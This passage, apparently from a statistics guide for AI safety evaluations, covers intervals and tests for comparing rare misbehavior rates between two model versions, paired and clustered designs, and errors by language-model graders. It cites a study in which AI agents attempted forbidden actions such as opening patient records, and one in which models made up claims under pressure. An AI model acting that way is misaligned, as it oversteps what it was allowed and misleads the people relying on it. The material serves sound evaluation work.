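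$$P(X_A=k\mid t) = \frac{\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{n_B}{t-k}\theta^k}{\sum_i\binom{n_A}{i}\binom{n_B}{t-i}\theta^i}.$$

The lower limit is the $\theta$ at which A has a 2.5% probability of a count at least as high as the one observed. The upper limit is the $\theta$ at which A has a 2.5% probability of a count at least as low. For 20 against 10, the limits are 0.90 and 4.86 (calculation). Fixing the total removes the unknown rates only for the odds ratio, so the difference and the ratio of rates have no matching interval. When misbehavior is rare, though, the odds ratio approximates the ratio of rates well.

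That guarantee makes the interval somewhat wider. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, show that limiting error to 2.5% in each tail is stricter than limiting it to 5% overall. In their example with 20 observations, using the overall 5% limit made the interval about 10% shorter on the log scale.

The table gives 95% intervals for A's rate relative to B's (calculation):

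| Method | 20 of 1,000 against 10 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 against 0 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 against 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz | 0.94 to 4.25 | none | none |
| Adjusted log | 0.93 to 4.09 | 0.61 to 199 | 0.25 to 65 |
| Koopman | 0.96 to 4.18 | 1.3 to infinity | 0.53 to infinity |
| Exact conditional (odds ratio) | 0.90 to 4.86 | 0.92 to infinity | 0.53 to infinity |

If neither version misbehaves in any trial, the data contain no information about the ratio, but they still limit the difference. With 1,000 trials of each version, the Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −0.38 to 0.38 percentage points (calculation).

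### How well do the ratio intervals perform?

Fagerland and colleagues calculated exact coverage for several ratio intervals, mostly with small groups. They found that the Katz interval was usually quite conservative, and its coverage was nearly always further from 95% than that of the other intervals. The adjusted log interval was slightly less conservative, but its coverage could fall well below 95% at rates where other methods performed well. Koopman's interval was almost always the best, and they recommend it for both small and large samples.

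The choice of interval can change the conclusion. In the epinephrine trial, the observed ratio of survival rates was 7.0, with a Katz interval of 0.91 to 54 and a Koopman interval of 1.21 to 43. Only the Koopman interval excludes equal survival. The original investigators reported an odds ratio of 8.6, with an exact conditional interval of 1.0 to 397.

Unequal group sizes made all the approximate ratio intervals less accurate. Katz's and Koopman's were affected least, but Koopman's coverage could be well below 95% when the rates were also small. With 10,000 trials of A, 200 of B and a true rate of 0.05% for both, the Koopman interval contains the true ratio of 1 only about 91% of the time. B misbehaves an average of 0.1 times in 200 trials, and a single misbehavior usually makes it look significantly worse than A (calculation).

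Studies disagree about the Katz interval. According to Fagerland and colleagues, Price and Bonett's *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions* (2008) found that the Katz interval's coverage was far too low even in moderately large samples. Fagerland and colleagues traced the disagreement to experiments in which the limits can't be computed. They counted the interval in those experiments as running from zero to infinity, so it always contained the true ratio. When they ignored those experiments, their results matched Price and Bonett's.

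When misbehavior is rare, the coverage of the Katz interval for the ratio can depend greatly on how we count experiments where the interval can't be computed. With 100 trials of each version and true rates of 2% and 1%, coverage is 99.9% if those experiments count as containing the true ratio and 55% if they count as missing it (calculation). Neither figure is much help to an evaluator who has just observed a zero and needs an interval.

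Fagerland and colleagues accept the Katz and adjusted log intervals once each group has at least 75 observations. That threshold is too low for rare misbehavior, because 75 trials at a true rate of 1% produce less than one misbehavior on average. In *Confidence Intervals and Tests for Comparisons of Binomial Proportions or Poisson Rates*, the manual for an R package, Laud (2026) strongly advises against using Katz's interval for any purpose. Laud also notes that Fagerland and colleagues seem to have labeled the Miettinen–Nurminen interval for a ratio as Koopman's, but the two are almost identical in samples of this size. When one group has 20 misbehaviors and the other has 10, Katz's interval is close to Koopman's, and an evaluator without special software can safely use it.

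### What to print beside either measure

The raw counts and numbers of trials should appear next to whichever measure comes first. An evaluator could write: "Version A misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 trials and version B in 10 of 1,000. The rate fell by 1.0 percentage point (95% Newcombe interval: −0.1 to 2.2). A's rate was 2.0 times B's (95% Koopman interval: 0.96 to 4.18)." Naming both versions makes clear which rate is divided by which.

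If version B never misbehaves in the trials, the evaluator should report the zero and, for the ratio, give an interval that extends to infinity but no point estimate. "Misbehavior was eliminated" would be an overstatement, since 0 of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.38% (calculation).

Percentages can't replace counts because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, a rounded percentage may fit several counts. If a report gives only "2%" for A and "1%" for B, with 1,000 trials each, A may have misbehaved 15 to 24 times and B 5 to 14 times. The observed ratio could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.8 (calculation).

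## What changes when trials are not independent or the grader makes mistakes?

The figure of 2,319 trials per version applies when trials are independent and the grader is always right. In real evaluations, usually neither is true. Giving both versions the same prompts can cut the required number by up to two thirds. Running each prompt several times can nearly triple it, and a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs can nearly double it.

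### When both versions face the same prompts

Suppose evaluators run versions A and B once each on the same 1,000 prompts. A misbehaves on 20 and B on 10, as before, but now we can also see how often both misbehaved on the same prompt:

| | B misbehaves | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misbehaves | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A does not | 5 | 975 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two versions behaved alike on 980 prompts, so those prompts don't help us tell which version is worse. The difference of one percentage point comes from the 15 prompts on which only A misbehaved and the five on which only B did. If the true rates are equal, each of these 20 discordant prompts is equally likely to count against either version.

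McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With $f$ prompts on which only A misbehaved and $g$ on which only B did,

$$z = \frac{f-g}{\sqrt{f+g}} = \frac{15-5}{\sqrt{20}} = 2.24,$$

and the two-sided p-value is 0.025 (calculation, as for all the worked figures below unless a source is named). The exact version replaces the normal curve with 20 flips of a fair coin. A split of 15 to 5 or worse, in either direction, has a probability of 0.041. The mid-P version subtracts the probability of getting exactly 15 to 5 in A's disfavor, 0.015, which leaves 0.027.

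The pooled z-test gave 0.066 for the same totals because it ignored the pairing. The result depends on how many failures the versions share:

| Prompts on which both misbehave | Only A, only B | Plain McNemar | Exact | Mid-P | Newcombe's paired interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 10 | 0.068 | 0.099 | 0.071 | −0.10 to 2.17 |
| 5 | 15, 5 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.09 to 2.02 |
| 10 | 10, 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.36 to 1.84 |

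Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates for these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the plain test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%. The exact test's rate averaged only 2%. The mid-P test's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit. The researchers recommend mid-P, or a slower unconditional test that is guaranteed to stay within the limit, and advise against the exact test.

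The choice of test can matter even when there are many pairs. In one example, 161 cancer patients had a second round of treatment, but only 22 changed status, 16 for the better and six for the worse. The plain test gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053. With rare misbehavior, the number of discordant prompts can be even smaller.

### Newcombe's interval for pairs

The paired interval starts from the same two Wilson intervals as the unpaired one and adds a term for the correlation between the versions. The lower limit for the fall is

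$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B) - \sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2 - 2\phi(\hat p_A-l_A)(u_B-\hat p_B) + (u_B-\hat p_B)^2},$$

and the upper limit uses $u_A$ and $l_B$ in the same way. The correlation $\phi$ comes from the paired table. If $e$ is the number of prompts on which both versions misbehave and $h$ the number on which neither does,

$$\phi = \frac{eh-fg}{\sqrt{(e+f)(g+h)(e+g)(f+h)}} = \frac{5\times975-15\times5}{\sqrt{20\times980\times10\times990}} = 0.34.$$

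If $\phi$ is zero, the formula reduces to the unpaired interval. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, favors a cautious version of $\phi$ that subtracts half the number of pairs from the numerator when it is positive, and uses zero if the result is negative. This lowers $\phi$ to 0.31 here and gives the intervals in the table.

The adjustment keeps coverage from falling far below 95%. Across 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, Newcombe found that the adjusted 95% interval averaged 96.7% coverage and never fell below 90%. Without the adjustment, average coverage was almost exactly 95%, but it fell as low as 64% when both versions would fail about half of the prompts, which isn't our situation. In a separate check closer to our situation, with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs and few discordant ones, the adjusted interval covered the true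 difference 97.8% of the time on average, so it is somewhat wider than it needs to be.

### How many pairs does a fall from 2% to 1% need?

Let $\psi$ be the probability that a prompt is discordant and $\delta$ the true fall. The normal formula for McNemar's test, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{\psi}+0.842\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The more failures the versions share, the smaller $\psi$ is:

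| Share of B's failures that are also A's | Discordant prompts | Correlation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as expected if failures are unrelated | 2.96% | 0 | 2,321 |
| Half | 2% | 0.34 | 1,568 |
| All | 1% | 0.70 | 783 |

Each pair is one run of A and one of B, so these figures can be compared directly with 2,319. If the failures of A and B are unrelated, pairing doesn't change the number of trials needed. If B fails only where A also fails, evaluators need about a third as many trials. The formula remains accurate even in that extreme case, where the exact test needs six failures by A alone and 783 pairs produce at least six about 79% of the time.

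Anthropic reports that frontier models' question scores correlate with each other at between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular benchmarks. If misbehavior were correlated to the same degree, pairing would reduce the number of trials needed by between a quarter and two thirds. But those benchmarks mostly measure ability, and a developer who trains away one kind of failure may introduce another. Evaluators therefore shouldn't count on this reduction until they have seen some paired results.

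Pairing can also reduce the amount of grading. If both versions give exactly the same response to a prompt, its score cancels out of the difference, so nobody needs to grade it (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026, *Scoring What Matters*). When the researchers compared two small models with lightly updated copies, this eliminated 56% and 90% of the grading that remained after they had removed duplicates. Long responses from separate runs rarely match word for word, so the researchers also generated responses in a way that makes matches more common.

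### Running each prompt several times

An evaluator who ignores pairing usually loses power but doesn't raise too many false alarms. Treating repeated runs of the same prompt as independent trials is more dangerous, because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Suppose evaluators run each prompt $m$ times. Some prompts provoke misbehavior more easily than others, so two runs of the same prompt agree more often than runs of two different prompts. The intraclass correlation $r$ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is zero if all prompts are equally likely to provoke misbehavior, and one if each prompt gives the same result on every run.

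Adding up $m$ runs of one prompt, each with variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, gives $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. The total variance is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)r\right].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With ten runs per prompt and $r = 0.2$, it is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. This raises the number of trials needed for each version from 2,319 to about 6,500, or 650 prompts run ten times each. Each extra run of the same prompt adds less information than the one before. At $r = 0.2$, one prompt provides at most as much information as five independent trials, no matter how many times it is run, so evaluators need at least 464 prompts per version.

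This calculation assumes that the versions have separate prompts. If they share prompts, some of the variation can cancel. Let $c$ be the correlation between a run of A and a run of B on the same prompt. The factor for the difference is then roughly $1+(m-1)r-mc$. If prompts that are risky for A are equally risky for B, $c$ equals $r$ and the factor is 0.8, so repeating prompts does not increase the number of trials needed. If the risks for A and B are unrelated, $c$ is 0 and the factor is 2.8 again. A design with ten runs per prompt could therefore require about 1,900 to 6,500 trials of each version.

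The design effect matters only when a claim covers prompts beyond the ones tested, as most claims about a model's safety do. For a fixed list of prompts, separate runs are independent given the prompt, and repeating them is a good way to measure the average rate on that list.

### Why exact tests and better intervals don't help

Fisher's exact test assumes that trials are independent. If one prompt always makes version A misbehave, running it ten times adds ten misbehaviors. Comparing those ten with none for version B gives a p-value of about 0.002, even though they all come from a single prompt.

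Newcombe's interval fails for a related reason. It is built from Wilson intervals, which use a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and this is too small by a factor equal to the design effect. With a design effect of 2.8 and separate prompts, a nominal 5% test in a large sample has a false-alarm rate of about 24%.

A rough correction for dependent trials is to divide both the misbehaviors and the trials by the design effect. With a design effect of 2.8, 20 and 10 misbehaviors in 1,000 trials each become about 7.1 and 3.6 in 357 trials each. Newcombe's unpaired interval for the difference in rates then runs from −1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, instead of −0.1 to 2.2.

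In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six AI agents attempted forbidden actions, such as opening patient records, under three kinds of system prompt. They ran each configuration three times and compared rates with z-tests that treated every run as independent. They acknowledge that the runs are positively correlated and that their standard errors are therefore too small. With three runs per configuration, the design effect can't exceed 3, so the standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to 1.7.

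Of their 18 planned comparisons, 16 remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. As a check, they kept only one randomly chosen run from each configuration, and 13 of the 16 remained significant. Some dependence remains because each scenario appears in two wordings. But safe-behavior rates differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between system prompts, depending on the model. Differences that large can remain significant even if the standard errors are well off, but a fall from 2% to 1% can't.

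Trials can be related even if no prompt repeats. Evaluators often write many prompts from one template, or set many tasks in one simulated company. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on math problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The intraclass correlation was 0.74 for these templates but about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository, so a value from one benchmark is a poor guess for another. Anthropic has found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as naive ones on popular benchmarks, which implies a design effect above nine.

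### Treating the prompt as the unit

The simplest remedy is a cluster-robust standard error. For each of the $k$ prompts, calculate $d_i$, A's observed rate on that prompt minus B's. The average $\bar d$ estimates the fall, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{k(k-1)}}.$$

This accounts for both pairing and repeated runs, and doesn't require an estimate of $r$. If several prompts share a template, the template should be the unit instead.

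The cluster bootstrap similarly resamples whole prompts instead of single trials, keeping all runs of a prompt together. A hierarchical model gives every prompt its own probability of misbehavior and estimates how much those probabilities vary. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses both a bootstrap of this kind and a mixed-effects model, a type of hierarchical model, to analyze repeated verdicts on the same items.

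All these methods work poorly when only a few prompts produce any misbehavior. Suppose evaluators have 100 prompts and all the misbehavior comes from three of them. About 5% of bootstrap resamples contain none of the three, and the rest differ mainly in how many times they include each one. If no prompt produces misbehavior, the cluster-robust, Wald and bootstrap intervals all shrink to a point. A hierarchical model still gives an interval, but with so little data the interval depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions about how prompts vary.

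Qiu shows that resampling can give poor coverage when there are few clusters. For the math problems, a bootstrap that resampled templates had 97% coverage with 50 templates but 85% with ten. For coding tasks from only two repositories, bootstrap coverage was 53%. Estimating $r$ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect gave coverage of 93% to 98%. Success was common in all of these tests, so this method could do worse for rare misbehavior, where $r$ is also harder to estimate.

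Evaluators can also record only whether each version misbehaved at least once on each prompt. They can then compare the paired results with McNemar's exact or mid-P test, provided both versions get the same number of runs on each prompt and the prompts are independent. This loses some information and compares a slightly different quantity, but it avoids counting repeated failures on one prompt as separate evidence.

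### What grader errors do to small rates

Language models grade most large safety evaluations, and they make two kinds of mistake. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real misbehavior that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is $p$, the apparent rate is

$$\text{sensitivity}\times p + \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p).$$

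If the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, A's true rate of 2% appears as 1.80 + 0.98 = 2.78%, and B's true rate of 1% appears as 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89%. More than half of the trials flagged for B are false positives. The fall from A to B shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.89, and A's rate appears to be about 1.5 times B's instead of twice.

False positives do most of the damage:

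| Grader | Apparent rates | Trials of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% and 1% | 2,319 |
| 90% sensitivity, no false positives | 1.8% and 0.9% | 2,580 |
| 100% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 2.98% and 1.99% | about 3,900 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 2.78% and 1.89% | about 4,500 |

The problem grows quickly as misbehavior becomes rarer. With the grader in the last row, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 222,000 trials of each version instead of about 23,500.

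### Correcting for known error rates

The standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation above for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a failure rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{apparent rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

For version A, this is (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 2%. If both versions have the same error rates, the false positives cancel when we subtract, and the true fall is the apparent fall divided by 0.89. This correction multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it removes the bias but doesn't recover lost power. Dividing by a constant doesn't correct the ratio, which depends directly on the false-positive rate.

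In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates by comparing the grader with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-\alpha)^2},$$

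where $\hat q$ is the apparent rate, $s$ the sensitivity, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the numbers of harmless and misbehaving runs that people have labeled.

When $\hat p$ is 1%, the sensitivity term almost vanishes because $\hat p^2$ is 0.0001, while the false-positive term keeps almost its full weight. If evaluators run 4,500 trials of B, have labels for 500 harmless runs and 50 misbehaviors, and get a corrected rate of 1%, the 95% margin is about 1.1 percentage points. It would be 0.45 points if they knew the grader's error rates exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels unequally to shorten the interval. For these rates, their formula implies labeling about 33 harmless runs for each misbehavior.

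Evaluators can combine this correction with resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. It ran 10,000 repetitions, each time resampling whole papers, drawing new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it gets right) and applying the correction. It drew those values from binomial distributions centered on the observed rates. That would be a mistake for a grader with no false positives in the calibration data, because every draw would give a false-positive rate of zero.

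The correction is of little use if a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on automated judges for agents that handle transactions, argues that a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. Even if evaluators knew that a judge caught 20% of misbehavior, zero flags in 1,000 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, five times the limit for a perfect grader.

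### When the grader treats the versions differently

So far, the grader has made the same kinds of mistake with both versions. But a new version may refuse in a different style, or explain a danger while declining to help, and a grader may misread it more or less often than the old one. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact effect on a comparison. The apparent difference minus the true difference is $b_A - b_B$, where

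$$b = \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p) - \text{miss rate}\times p$$

for each version. At small rates, $b$ is almost equal to the false-positive rate, so a change of one point in that rate can create or hide a fall of one point.

Suppose both versions truly misbehave in 1.5% of runs and the grader catches 90% of the misbehavior, but it wrongly flags 1.5% of A's harmless runs and 0.5% of B's. The apparent rates are then 2.83% for A and 1.84% for B. With 4,500 trials of each version, evaluators would find a statistically significant improvement about 87% of the time, although there is none, and running more trials would make this error more likely. Grader mistakes can also hide a real improvement. If the true rates are 2% for A and 1% for B, and the grader still catches 90% of misbehavior but has a false-positive rate of 1% for A and 2% for B, the apparent rates are 2.78% for A and 2.88%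 for B, so B looks slightly worse.

A grader can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes on some types of prompt than on others. Crayton asked six models about people, places and films that don't exist, then applied different kinds of pressure in follow-up prompts. The automatic grader had a high overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false positives) of 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the types of prompt. With 48 responses of each type, that spread could be partly chance. In one comparison, by the automatic grader's labels, insisting that the model knew the answer seemed to raise the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points. By the labels of a second language model, used as the reference, the rise on the same responses was only 2.3 points, and no human checked which grader was right.

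Correcting both versions with one set of grader error rates can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the grader and a shared correction, it appeared to be 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points worse. The grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Separate corrections gave an interval from 64 points worse to 53 points better for Gemma.

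That grader was exceptionally poor, but the lesson applies to better ones. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's quality separately for each model and reporting the gap between the two estimates. The PPI++ method, which starts from the human-labeled average and refines it with the grader's scores, performed best in these tests and at least got the direction right. It is limited for rare misbehavior because 500 randomly chosen runs at a true rate of 1% contain about five misbehaviors.

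Even small changes to the grader's instructions between versions can affect the comparison. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and found that graders reversed up to 9.1% of their verdicts, in addition to those they reversed when the wording stayed the same. Many of the test cases were deliberately ambiguous, and a larger, more recent grader showed no additional reversals. But a grader far more stable than the worst of these could still distort a difference of one percentage point between two rates.

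At low rates, people can deal with false positives by reading every run that the grader flags. With 2,580 trials of each version and the grader described above, that is only about 120 runs in total. If the readers don't know which version produced each run and judge them all correctly, they remove the false positives, and 2,580 trials of each version are enough instead of 4,500. But the readers won't find misbehavior that the grader missed. If B's misbehavior is subtler than A's, the grader may catch less of it, and B will look safer than it is. To check for this, evaluators need known examples of misbehavior from both versions.
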